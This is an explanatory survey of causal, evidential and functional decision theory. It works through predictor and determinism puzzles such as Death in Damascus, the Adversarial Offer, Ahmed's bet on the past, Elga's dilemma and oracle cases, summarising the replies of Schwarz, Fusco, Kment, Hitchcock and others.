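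An EDT agent considers both cities equally fatal. A LessWrong entry, also called *Death in Damascus*, concludes that the agent would choose the city where it could spend its last day more comfortably. An FDT agent would do the same if the appointment book came from a model of its reasoning. The entry adds that an FDT agent should first ask how Death decides whom to warn. If someone would die only by staying in Damascus and would flee if warned, giving them the warning would make it false.

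### Ratifiable acts

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea of ratifiability to handle problems like Newcomb's within his own evidential theory, according to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best by causal standards once the agent is sure of choosing it. Write V(b; a) for the causal value of act b, calculated with the beliefs the agent would have if it were sure of choosing a. Then a is ratifiable when

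V(a; a) ≥ V(b; a) for every available act b.

In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. When Death is waiting, neither city is ratifiable, because a man sure of going to Aleppo values Aleppo at 0 and Damascus at 1. With the cake, both cities are ratifiable.

Schwarz describes two rules that philosophers in the 1980s proposed adding to CDT. Under both, the agent takes the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility, but under the second, each act's expected utility is calculated on the supposition that the agent chooses it. The rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the cake in Aleppo would be twice as good, and the man is 90% confident of staying in Damascus. Under the first rule, Damascus is worth 0.9 to him and Aleppo 0.2, so he stays. Under the second, Damascus is worth 1 and Aleppo 2, so he goes to Aleppo.

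Neither rule helps against Death, since no act is ratifiable. Schwarz notes that such rules often give no guidance in the cases that prompted them. Ratifiability still matters outside these rules, partly because some learning algorithms can converge only to ratifiable policies.

The man could also remain undecided, since at even credences both cities are worth 0.5 and he has no reason to prefer either. But he will end up in one of them, and Schwarz points out that this solution becomes implausible if someone can predict how his indecision will end. Introspection does not settle the matter either. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) extends a model by Simon Huttegger that develops the tickle defence and brings the advice of EDT and CDT together, but the extended model gives no resolute answer in unstable cases like this one.

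### A game that CDT never leaves

In *ACDT*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) discusses a repeated game called "predictors exist". In each round, the player says "zero", says "one" or leaves. If the player answers as the predictor forecast, the player loses 1 and there is another round. If the forecast is wrong, the player wins 3 and the game ends. Leaving also ends the game, with no further gain or loss.

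Let q be a CDT player's credence that the forecast is "zero". Its answer has no effect on the forecast, so the two answers are worth

"one": 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1

"zero": 3(1 − q) − q = 3 − 4q.

The expected values of the two answers always add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. If q is 0.7, saying "one" is worth 1.8. In the worst case, when the player's credences are even, each answer is worth 1. Leaving is worth 0, so the player answers. A perfect predictor has forecast whichever answer the player gives, so the player loses 1. After a hundred rounds the player has lost 100, despite expecting to gain at least 1 each time. None of the player's acts is ratifiable, since even a player sure of leaving would expect to gain by answering.

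If the forecast is right with probability r whichever answer the player gives, then under EDT answering has an expected value of 3(1 − r) − r = 3 − 4r. An EDT player therefore leaves at once if it thinks the predictor is right more than 75% of the time. An FDT player does the same if the predictor models its reasoning. If the predictor relies on a trait unrelated to that reasoning, an FDT player treats the forecast as fixed and keeps playing.

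The figure of +1 covers a single round, but a player that looks ahead may calculate differently. Suppose it expects that losing this round would lead to k more losses. At even credences, answering is then worth ½ × 3 − ½ × (1 + k), or 1 − k/2, so the player should leave now if it expects more than two further losses. CDT allows this expectation because it treats the player's later choices like any other facts the player can forecast. But if the player decides it would leave after the next loss, k drops to zero and one more round again seems worth 1, so it could keep playing indefinitely while always intending to stop after one more round.

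### The Adversarial Offer

A version of *Death in Damascus* on the Alignment Forum adds a bookie who sells the man a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. The ticket seems worth $5.50 to a CDT agent who thinks he has an even chance of surviving, though by hypothesis it will never pay. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a more careful trap, the Adversarial Offer.

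A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. For now, the buyer cannot randomise in a way that is unpredictable to the seller.

If the buyer takes a box, there is a 25% chance that it contains $3, so the seller's expected profit is

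$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

An EDT buyer values buying at −$0.25 and declines. A CDT buyer uses its credences about yesterday's prediction without conditioning on its choice. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be its credences that the seller predicted it would take the first box, the second box or neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, for an expected gain of at least $0.50, so the CDT buyer buys it. After buying it, the buyer updates on its choice, agrees with the seller that the box is worth $0.75, and regrets the purchase.

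This is a stronger objection to CDT than the argument that one-boxers end up richer. In Newcomb's problem, a defender of CDT can reply that the two-boxer was offered less money to begin with. Here, at least one box contained money, and the buyer could have kept its dollar by walking away. The seller also has a motive to offer the deal, whereas nobody gains by running Newcomb's problem.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the expected loss into a guaranteed one by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A CDT buyer knows on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 by doing so, so it pays the $0.20. Refusing both offers would have cost nothing, but the buyer cannot bind itself on Monday to refuse on Tuesday.

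Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* uses the same change of view in a more general argument. An agent bets on its causal expectations while it is choosing and on its updated expectations immediately afterwards, so a trader can profit from the difference. For instance, the trader could sell the buyer a box for $1 and buy it back a moment later for $0.80. Oesterheld and Conitzer put their extra choice before the sale because a buyer that foresaw the second trade might refuse the first.

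A random guess between the two boxes would be right half the time, and Oesterheld and Conitzer calculate that the seller can profit with any accuracy above that if she adjusts the prize. At 51%, she makes a profit by putting anything between $2 and about $2.04 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. People are often that predictable. One online program for playing rock-paper-scissors had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it had lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. Someone who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

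In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends a version of CDT that avoids the loss. He thinks an act should maximise expected utility at the moment of choice, given the agent's up-to-date beliefs about what it will do. No option in the Adversarial Offer meets this condition, so the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes an expected profit and does better than an EDT agent. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz suggests that declining is still intuitively better than buying in that case, but allows that the rules of rationality might not determine what to do. The defence therefore works when the seller cannot predict the buyer, but the Adversarial Offer was designed for buyers she can predict.

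Schwarz also discusses a game of Gallow's in which staying undecided does not help. The player has taken one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. The predictor has put $0 in the box she expects the player to end up with, $100 in the one after it and −$100 in the third. If a player holding A is sure of keeping it, it believes that B contains $100, so swapping would gain it $40 after the fee, while keeping A would gain it nothing. If it is sure of swapping, it believes that A contains −$100 and B contains $0, so it would lose $60 by swapping and $100 by keeping A. Swapping is therefore ratifiable and keeping is not, so a CDT player pays $60 for an empty box. Schwarz replies that the game favours EDT agents, as Newcomb's problem does, because the predictor puts −$100 in the box a CDT player is holding and nothing in an EDT player's.

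Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a different fix. The buyer could consider several probability distributions, including one in which the first box is probably empty and one in which the second is, and judge each purchase by the worst of them. It would then buy neither box, but it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. However, the buyer would be turning down two bets knowing that at least one of them would win, which some philosophers consider irrational.

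### What a coin changes

A player can profit in these games by tossing a coin that the predictor cannot foresee. In Armstrong's game, a player that does this wins 3 half the time and loses 1 otherwise, for an average gain of 1 a round. A CDT player at even credences wrongly expects the same average from answering without a coin. In the Adversarial Offer, choosing a box by coin toss brings an expected profit of $0.50.

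| Act in Armstrong's game | CDT value at even credences | EDT value against a perfect predictor of deliberate answers | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "zero" or "one" | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yet a CDT agent never strictly prefers to toss the coin. If the coin selects one act with probability t and another with probability 1 − t, the causal value of tossing it is t · V₁ + (1 − t) · V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the causal values of the two acts. This average cannot exceed the larger of V₁ and V₂, so the better act is always at least as good as tossing. When the acts tie, the agent may toss the coin, but a predictor can exploit the agent if it breaks ties by habit instead. A one-cent difference between the boxes can also remove the tie, as in No Difference.

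Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) turns this into an objection to CDT. For a small fee, the man in Damascus can choose his city by tossing an unpredictable coin, which cuts his chance of dying from nearly 1 to one half. If he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, CDT already assigns each city a 50% chance of survival, so under CDT he seems to have no reason to pay. Similarly, in Armstrong's game, an EDT player would pay up to 1 for a single toss, while a CDT player would pay nothing.

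Requiring the agent to choose a ratifiable act would solve the original Adversarial Offer if coin tosses count as acts, because tossing a fair coin to choose between the boxes is ratifiable. The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise. Then no act is ratifiable, including the coin toss, since a buyer sure of tossing the coin would rather buy nothing. Alternatively, she could watch the buyer and empty the boxes if it takes out a coin. Tossing would then cause a loss of about $1, so a CDT buyer would choose without the coin and be exploited as in the original offer.

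### Can the agent learn that it is predictable?

The Adversarial Offer is a counterexample to the explanation that CDT agents incur these losses because they can never learn that the predictor is good at predicting them. The buyer knows the seller's accuracy from the start, uses it on Monday to forecast a loss, and uses it again on Tuesday after paying. But the knowledge has no effect while the buyer is choosing, because CDT evaluates each box without conditioning on the choice.

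Some learners do fail in the way the explanation describes. One example is a player in Armstrong's game that treats forecasts as independent draws with unknown odds, estimates the odds from past forecasts, and says "zero" in a tie. It begins by saying "zero", and the forecast is "zero". It now considers "zero" more likely and says "one", but the forecast is "one". The tally is even again, so it returns to "zero". The player alternates forever, with its estimate always at or near one half, because its model excludes the possibility that forecasts match its answers.

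A better learner would count the matches too, and soon become confident that the next forecast would match its next answer. If it then followed ordinary CDT, it would still play, as the buyer does. Learning to expect the match and acting on that expectation are separate problems, and a defense of CDT has to address both.

### Adding links to the causal graph

In Armstrong's own proposal, ACDT, the agent cuts the links that lead into its decision, as an ordinary CDT agent does, but then considers possible links from the decision to every other node, including past events. It learns from experience which graph predicts best, and chooses by ordinary causal calculation in that graph. After a few rounds of the repeated game, the graph with an arrow from the answer to the forecast predicts better than the graph without one. In the new graph, either answer loses 1, so the agent leaves.

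An ACDT agent has to learn from its losses that its causal graph needs an arrow from its act to the prediction. Armstrong acknowledges that this is slow and that the agent needs quite a few examples before it accepts an unusual set-up. It would still buy a box in an Adversarial Offer that it met only once, unless it had learnt to generalise from other agents or similar problems. In Newcomb's problem, it must also have tried both acts, and an agent that begins with the ordinary causal graph has no reason to try one-boxing. Armstrong suggests giving the agent suitable prior beliefs about graphs. That would help, but the designer would then be supplying what the agent was supposed to learn.

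ACDT must also tell useful links from misleading ones. Armstrong discusses a blackmailer who knows whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000, and can predict whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter. The blackmailer sends the letter only if the house is sound and the agent would pay, or if it has termites and the agent would not. Among people who get the letter, those who pay never have termites and those who refuse always do, even though paying does not get rid of termites. Armstrong expects ACDT to learn eventually that an arrow from paying to termites does not make its model more accurate. This seems right if the agent also learns about houses whose owners got no letter. If it learns only from cases where a letter was sent, the arrow fits the data perfectly, and the agent pays.

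An agent that never sees the result of another's prediction, or even whether the predictor exists, has no evidence for comparing a causal graph that includes a link to the predictor with one that omits it. Armstrong grants that ACDT's behaviour would then depend on how it generalises from cases it has seen.

### Being the predictor's simulation

Neal argues that a participant in Newcomb's problem may be the predictor's simulation. This argument does not change the causal graph or require the act to influence the past, because the simulated agent chooses before the predictor fills the box. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this possibility arises with any reliable predictor. If the predictor could not reproduce some process in the agent's mind, the agent could use that process to make choices the predictor would get wrong.

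One caveat in the post is that a simulated agent might not care what its real counterpart receives. The claim about predictors also looks too strong for the Adversarial Offer, where the seller needs only 51% accuracy and might get it from a record of past choices. A buyer who knows that the seller uses such a record has no reason to consider itself a simulation.

The agent still plays Armstrong's game even if the predictor simulates it perfectly. Suppose the agent may be the real player or the simulation, and let x be its credence that its counterpart says "one". If the agent is real, the counterpart's answer has determined the forecast. If it is simulated, its own answer will determine the forecast and the counterpart will play. Either way, the real player wins 3 if the two answers differ and loses 1 if they match. Saying "one" is therefore worth 3 − 4x and saying "zero" is worth 4x − 1,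 and one of these is always at least 1, as before. Leaving earns nothing if the agent is real. If it is simulated, leaving at best leads the predictor to make one of the same two forecasts.

The argument works in Newcomb's problem because the predictor fills the box if the simulated agent one-boxes, and this benefits the real agent whatever it then does. In Armstrong's game, an answer's value depends only on whether it differs from the counterpart's, and CDT holds the counterpart's answer fixed. Each copy therefore expects to gain by differing from the other, even though both will give the same answer.

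### Beliefs that favour the best advance policy

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask which beliefs about whether one is the agent or part of the predictor would lead CDT to accept the ex ante optimal policy. This is the policy that an agent would have judged best in advance, using probabilities conditional on each policy.

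Take a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. In advance, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000, a difference of $499,000. We can model this predictor as tossing a coin, filling the box at random on heads and simulating the agent on tails. The agent could then be the real one after heads, the real one after tails, or the simulation after tails. In one run of the problem, the expected number of agents in each position is one half. A rule called Generalised Thirding assigns credence in proportion to these numbers, so each position gets one third. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is real, so its causal advantage is

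⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 ≈ $332,667.

The expected number of decisions in a run is one and a half, and multiplying the causal advantage by that number gives exactly $499,000. With these credences, an act's causal value is proportional to how much the policy's advance value changes when the policy shifts slightly towards that act. No small shift can improve the best advance policy, so that policy is ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to predictors and other agents whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy in more complicated ways, provided the dependence is smooth. The predictor need not run any simulations. The agent instead gives more credence to being a given part of the world the more strongly that part's behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy.

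A policy can be ratifiable without being the best. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea decides whether to cooperate with her twin Theodora, who reasons in a similar way and has to make the same decision twice. Theodora's chance of cooperating each time depends on p, the probability with which Dorothea cooperates. The best policy, p ≈ 0.88, is ratifiable and has an expected utility of about 2.19. Never cooperating is also ratifiable and is worth about 2.08. But so is p ≈ 0.36, the worst policy of all, which is worth only about 1.68. If Dorothea expects to follow it, her beliefs give her no reason to change. The theory shows that a CDT agent may follow the best policy but does not guarantee that it will.

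The agent must also be able to randomise. If the real player and the simulation can toss separate coins in a single round of Armstrong's game, the best advance policy is to toss, and this policy is ratifiable. Without coins, the best policy is to leave, which is not ratifiable unless the agent is certain that it is the simulation. An agent sure that it will leave would expect to gain by answering if it were the real player, and answering would do no harm if it were the simulation, because the real player would leave anyway.

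Cooper and colleagues also prove that no reasonable set of such beliefs can succeed in every problem where the dependence jumps. Beliefs are reasonable in their sense if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that could not arise. There is such a jump with the seller who leaves both boxes empty if there is any chance that the buyer will randomise. The best policy to choose in advance is to buy nothing. But a buyer who is sure it will decline believes that both boxes are full, so CDT tells it to buy one if it gives any credence to being the real buyer.

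## Choices already fixed by the past

The predictors in these games are people or machines, and perhaps none of them would be perfect. But if determinism is true, the past state of the world and the laws of nature together entail everything anyone will do. They would then be a perfect forecast of every choice, and no choice would affect them.

### Betting on the Past

Arif Ahmed bases a bet on this idea in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft of his 2014 article *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*. Suzie believes that determinism is true but that she still chooses freely, so it makes sense for her to ask what she should do. She must accept one of two bets, raising her hand for Bet 1 or lowering it for Bet 2. Both are bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, entails that she now lowers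 her hand.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 has the better payoff whether P is true or false. But Suzie knows in advance that if she raises her hand, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. EDT therefore values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1, and recommends Bet 2.

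CDT reaches the opposite answer as follows.

1. Suzie cannot affect the distant past or the laws, so P has the same probability, p, whichever bet she takes.
2. Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1.
3. Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p), or 11p − 10.
4. Bet 1 is therefore worth $9 more, whatever p is.

The problem comes from the $10 prize, which Suzie would win only if P were true and she raised her hand. If P is true, the past and the laws entail that she lowers it, so nobody will ever collect the prize. Suzie can work this out, but CDT still gives the prize a weight of p.

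CDT does so because Ahmed's version of it asks what would happen if the agent acted differently, and follows David Lewis's account of such claims. On that account, we imagine a world that matches ours until shortly before the act. A "small miracle" then occurs, such as a neuron firing when our laws entail that it would not, and events follow our laws again from there. The distant past is the same in both worlds, so if P is true in ours, it is still true in the imagined one, even though Suzie raises her hand there. Ahmed concludes that taking Bet 1 amounts to betting at 10 to 1 that something will break the laws of nature in the next few minutes, when Suzie is certain that nothing will.

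One could object that the table should omit the two impossible outcomes, and that Bet 2 is clearly better without them. Ahmed replies that CDT has to include them, because Suzie gives P some credence until she decides, and CDT applies that same credence to both bets.

Further deliberation doesn't change CDT's advice here, although it did in Damascus. If Suzie becomes sure that she will take Bet 2, then p is 1, and Bet 1 seems to be worth $10 and Bet 2 only $1. If she becomes sure that she will take Bet 1, then p is 0, and Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 −$10. CDT prefers Bet 1 in both cases, so Bet 1 is the only ratifiable act.

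### Is it just Newcomb's problem again?

The bet has the structure of Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, so a defender of CDT might accept the loss as two-boxers do. Ahmed thinks the bet is harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem. Everyone he has tried it on prefers Bet 2, including defenders of CDT, who insisted that their theory did not really recommend Bet 1. And Suzie only has to believe in determinism, as many sensible people do, not in a supernatural predictor.

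Ahmed adds that the argument does not depend on strict determinism. Suppose the laws make some fact Q about the distant past 20% likely if Suzie takes bet A and 80% likely if she takes bet B. Bet A pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise. Bet B pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. CDT prefers A because it comes out $2 ahead of B whether or not Q is true, but on average A loses 20 cents and B gains 20 cents.

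In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz argues that the way Ahmed presents the bet makes Bet 2 look better than it is. If the person offering the bets settles them by watching Suzie's hand, her payoff depends on her act, which she controls, so CDT also recommends Bet 2. The same is true if P means only that the past, whatever it was like, causes her to lower her hand, because she could make that false by raising it. The bet is a problem for CDT only if P is a claim about what the world was like long ago and the payoff depends on that. Schwarz thinks this version resembles Newcomb's problem, and he leans tentatively towards raising the hand. He considers a related bet about the laws of nature a much more serious challenge.

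### Elga's dilemma

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021), Adam Elga combines a bet on the laws of nature with a Newcomb problem about the past. Let D be the proposition that a particular set of deterministic laws holds without exception. The agent thinks D is more likely true than false.

- **Betting on the laws.** The agent raises its hand to endorse D or keeps it down to deny D. It cares only about endorsing truths and denying falsehoods, and gets 1 for doing so and 0 otherwise.
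- **Newcomb on the past.** Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent now raises its hand. The agent gets a large prize M if H is true, whatever it does, and a small prize T if it keeps its hand down.

It seems obvious that someone who believes D should endorse it. Anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should also keep their hand down in Newcomb on the past, because doing so adds T and cannot affect H. Elga proves that no theory can give both answers if it values each act by its expected utility on the supposition that the agent does it, and uses the same method of supposing in both problems. EDT and the main versions of CDT are all such theories.

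The proof assigns a letter to each probability that the theory might use.

| Supposed act | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Keep hand down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros mark impossible combinations. For example, if H and D are both true, the agent's hand goes up. Endorsing D is worth a and denying it is worth d + f, so the bet on the laws requires a > d + f. In Newcomb on the past, raising the hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. Keeping it down is better for all positive prizes M and T only if d ≥ a + b. The bet on the laws therefore requires a > d, while Newcomb on the past requires d ≥ a.

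Suppose the agent is 90% confident of D. If supposing an act never changes its credence in D, then a and e are both 0.9. If supposing an act never changes its credence in H either, then d equals a + b, which is at least 0.9. The two assumptions conflict, because d and e are in the same row, which must add up to 1, so they cannot both be that high. Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014) that an agent cannot hold both the past and the laws fixed and still vary its choice.

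Elga, himself a causal decision theorist, does not say which assumption to give up. One option is to hold that the past would have been different if the agent had acted differently, even though the act does not cause the past. This gives the intuitive answer about the laws but requires abandoning two-boxing in Newcomb on the past.

Another option is to deny that CDT applies to these cases. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, argues that under determinism one of the two acts is incompatible with the true account of what depends on what, so it has no defined causal value. Schwarz is tempted to say that there is no fact about what the agent should do. Ahmed objects to such responses, arguing that people who believe in determinism still have to make decisions and that a decision theory should be able to advise them.

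### Fusco's reply

*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco, 2023) defends CDT by treating the laws as a predictor. Elga assumes that the agent uses the same credences to evaluate its acts in both problems. But Fusco points out that an agent's credences about its own acts can shift as it decides, and that different prizes can shift them in different directions. When the agent leans towards raising its hand, it becomes more confident that D predicted this.

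In one example, a woman lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can either stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left either $10 in Hoboken, having predicted that the woman would stay, or $15 in Secaucus, having predicted that she would go. She starts out 75% confident that she will stay, so staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going has an expected value of $3.75. On Skyrms's model of deliberation, she gradually becomes more confident that she will choose the act that currently looks better, until she is sure she will stay.

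Suppose instead that the predictor has put $20 in the woman's bank account if the predictor expected her to stay, and that $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. This is a Newcomb problem, and going is worth $5 more whatever the woman believes. She starts with the same credences as before but ends up sure of going. According to Fusco, Elga's proof shows only that no agent can make both of the choices Elga recommends while using the same credences at the moment of acting. It does not rule out an agent that starts with the same credences in both problems and then revises them differently.

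If the agent faces both of Elga's problems at once, their payoffs add together. Keeping the hand down is then sure to be better only if T is worth more than being right about D, so CDT no longer has to recommend it in every case.

The reply shows that deliberation can separate two choices that begin with the same credences. But it works only if CDT favours endorsing D under some set of credences, and it is hard to see how CDT could. Suppose the agent is 90% confident of D and is now sure that it will raise its hand. It must then be at least 90% confident of H, because D and the raised hand entail H. Endorsing D is worth 0.9. To evaluate denying D, the agent supposes that its hand stays down while its credence in H stays the same, as Fusco's own rule for causally independent facts requires. H and D cannot both be true if the hand stays down, so the probability that D is false is then at least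 0.9. Denying D is therefore worth at least as much as endorsing it.

The same argument works for any credences the agent might reach by deliberating. To escape it, CDT would have to stop holding H fixed in the bet on the laws while still holding it fixed in Newcomb on the past. Elga mentions that one could use different methods of supposing in different problems, but says it is not obvious how to choose between them. Fusco says her approach does not need to settle whether a different act would have meant a different past or different laws, but the bet on the laws seems to require an answer.

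### Kment's mixture of CDT and EDT

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, propose a simple repair to CDT in which the agent ignores outcomes it knows would break the laws of nature and rescales the remaining probabilities. In Ahmed's bet, the only outcomes left are a $1 loss for Bet 1 and a $1 win for Bet 2. In the usual Newcomb's problem, no outcomes are ignored, so the agent still takes both boxes.

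Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, shows that this repair fails in a case involving a coin. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 60% chance of tails. Raising a hand wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and lowering it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Either act could win or lose without breaking any laws, so the repaired theory ignores nothing and, like CDT, recommends raising the hand. But if a person raises a hand, P is false and they win only on heads, so they have a 40% chance of winning. A person who lowers it wins on tails and has a 60% chance.

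Kment proposes a more thorough change. He thinks an agent should evaluate an act on the assumption that the facts its decision does not affect, including the past and the laws, leave that act possible. Sometimes those facts also settle whether the agent performs the act. Let w be the agent's credence that they settle it, given that the act is possible. The act's value is then

w × (its evidential value if they settle it) + (1 − w) × (its causal value if they do not).

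Suzie is certain that the past and the laws settle what she does, so w is 1, and she should follow EDT and take Bet 2. An agent should follow CDT if it is certain that nothing beyond its influence settles its choice.

The weight w is not simply the agent's credence in determinism. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem gives 40% credence to the past and the laws settling that it will one-box, 40% to their settling that it will two-box, and 20% to their leaving both acts open. One-boxing is possible in only 60% of these cases, and the past and laws settle it in two thirds of those, so w is 2/3. The same is true for two-boxing. If the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent thinks a full box is 50% likely when both acts are open, the values are

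one-boxing: ⅔ × $990,000 + ⅓ × $500,000 ≈ $826,667

two-boxing: ⅔ × $11,000 + ⅓ × $501,000 ≈ $174,333.

The agent should therefore one-box. With these prizes, one-boxing is better whenever w is above about 0.1%. Kment's theory thus recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, as CDT does, only to people who are almost certain that nothing beyond their influence settles what they do. This is a serious drawback for anyone who adopted CDT because of that problem.

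Kment accepts that the theory must give up the principle behind two-boxing, that an act is better if it does better in every state the agent cannot affect, but he thinks Ahmed's bet refutes that principle anyway. The theory's advice can also change abruptly. If an agent is certain that the past and the laws give one of its acts a 99.99% chance without settling it, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If the agent becomes certain that they do settle it, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Kment replies that the agent's credence in a full box, given that an act is possible, jumps at the same point. This explains the change, but it may not reassure someone who doubts that these are the right credences to use.

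The theory can even recommend denying a law that the agent believes. In one of Kment's examples, an agent must assert or deny a deterministic law L. The agent has 60% credence that L is true and determines that the agent will deny it, 10% that L is true and determines that the agent will assert it, and 30% that L is false and both acts are open. Asserting L is possible in 40% of cases, and L is true in a quarter of those. Denying L is possible in 90%, and L is false in a third of those. The theory therefore recommends denying L, although the agent is 70% confident that it is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection.

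### What functional decision theory would advise

Ahmed, Elga, Fusco and Kment do not apply FDT to these cases, so its advice here is inferred from the theory's definition. Although the world in 10 million BC contained no copy of Suzie's decision procedure, P concerns what that world and the laws *entail*, and working this out in full would require working out what her procedure does. If FDT counts this as a logical link, P is true when her procedure outputs "lower" and false when it outputs "raise". Bet 2 is then worth $1 and Bet 1 −$1, as under EDT.

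By the same reasoning, an FDT agent would endorse D in the bet on the laws, since D does not depend on the agent's decision procedure. In Newcomb on the past, it would raise its hand to get M, and so would reject the two-boxing half of Elga's dilemma.

This inference depends on the description of P. A list of the particle arrangements in 10 million BC that lead to a lowered hand would pick out the same possible pasts as P. But whether the particles were in one of those arrangements looks like an ordinary physical fact, and FDT holds such facts fixed unless they depend on the agent's procedure. With this description, an FDT agent might take Bet 1. FDT's proponents would need to say which description matters, the same problem they already face with predictors that do not model the agent.

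## Oracles that report the future

The distant past may entail what Suzie will do, but nobody could work out her choice from it. An oracle with foreknowledge could tell her what she will choose, because her later choice would cause its report.

David Lewis set such cases aside when he formulated his version of CDT. In 1981 he called them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems" and said he had no firm views about them (quoted in Price 2011, *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*). A year later he wrote to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz that it was completely unclear to him what it would be rational to do in them.

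One difficulty for CDT is deciding what to hold fixed. The forecast in Newcomb's problem is plainly fixed, but an oracle may report an outcome that the agent's act helps to cause. The agent then has a reason to hold the outcome fixed, because it knows what the outcome is, and a reason to let it vary, because the act can affect it.

Foreknowledge can also make a rational person's credence in an event differ from its known objective chance. Lewis held that the two should normally be equal, a rule he called the Principal Principle, but he made an exception for "inadmissible" evidence, such as news from a crystal ball. Someone who learns from an oracle that a fair coin will land tails should expect tails, even if the chance of tails is still one half. It is then unclear whether to use the credence or the chance to calculate expected utility.

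### A sticker that moves nothing

Gallow's first case, Sticker, adapts an unpublished example by J. T. Roberts. There are two Christmas gifts, one for the agent and one for its sister. One contains a toy that both want and the other contains a lump of coal. The agent has to put a sticker on one of the gifts, which doesn't affect who opens which. An oracle announces that the toy is in the gift the agent will put the sticker on.

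The agent could make this announcement false by moving the sticker, but it cannot affect who gets the toy, which is all it cares about. Let the toy be worth 1 and the coal 0, and let t be the agent's credence that its own gift holds the toy. Under CDT, both placements are worth t, while under EDT, putting the sticker on its own gift is worth 1 and putting it on its sister's is worth 0. This case has the same structure as No Difference, with an oracle in place of the predictor.

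To work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, Gallow imagines a choice that does not depend on its usual causes and asks what would follow from it. The toy then stays where Santa put it. One might object that the oracle had already spoken, so it would have made the same announcement whatever the agent did, and if the agent had put the sticker on its sister's gift, the toy would have been in that gift. People do usually imagine acting differently by keeping everything that led up to the act the same. Gallow points out that nobody can do this consistently here, because the choice helped cause the announcement and the announcement may have influenced the choice, so the choice could be among its own causes.

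Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, uses causal graphs to analyse decisions involving crystal balls and time travellers. His rule has the same ingredients as CDT but combines them in a different order. CDT updates on all the evidence and then supposes the act. Hitchcock's rule supposes the act and then updates on the evidence. If C stands for the agent's credences before any evidence, E for the evidence, and a subscript A for imaging on act A, the two probabilities are

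CDT: (C | E)ₐ

Hitchcock's rule: (Cₐ) | E.

Suppose that, before the announcement, the toy is equally likely to be in either gift, the sticker is equally likely to go on either, and the two placements are independent. Each of the four possible combinations then has a probability of ¼.

- **CDT.** The announcement leaves two possibilities, each with probability ½. Either the agent has the toy and puts the sticker on its own gift, or it has the coal and puts the sticker on its sister's. Supposing a different placement moves the sticker but not the toy, so both placements are worth ½.
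- **Hitchcock's rule.** Supposing that the sticker goes on the agent's own gift leaves the toy and the coal equally likely. The announcement then rules out the coal, so this placement is worth 1. Supposing that the sticker goes on the sister's gift also leaves them equally likely, but now the announcement rules out the toy, and the placement is worth 0.

The order makes no difference if the evidence concerns only things that the act cannot affect, because supposing the act does not change the probability of that evidence. The two rules therefore agree in Newcomb's problem.

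Hitchcock's rule develops an idea from Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, who regard a free choice as an intervention from outside the causal system. They conclude that CDT and EDT disagree about what a choice is, not about how to value acts. An agent can follow EDT in seeking the best news, provided the news is that it has *intervened* to perform the act. Hitchcock's rule applies this policy to all of an agent's evidence, and in Sticker it gives the answer most people would find natural.

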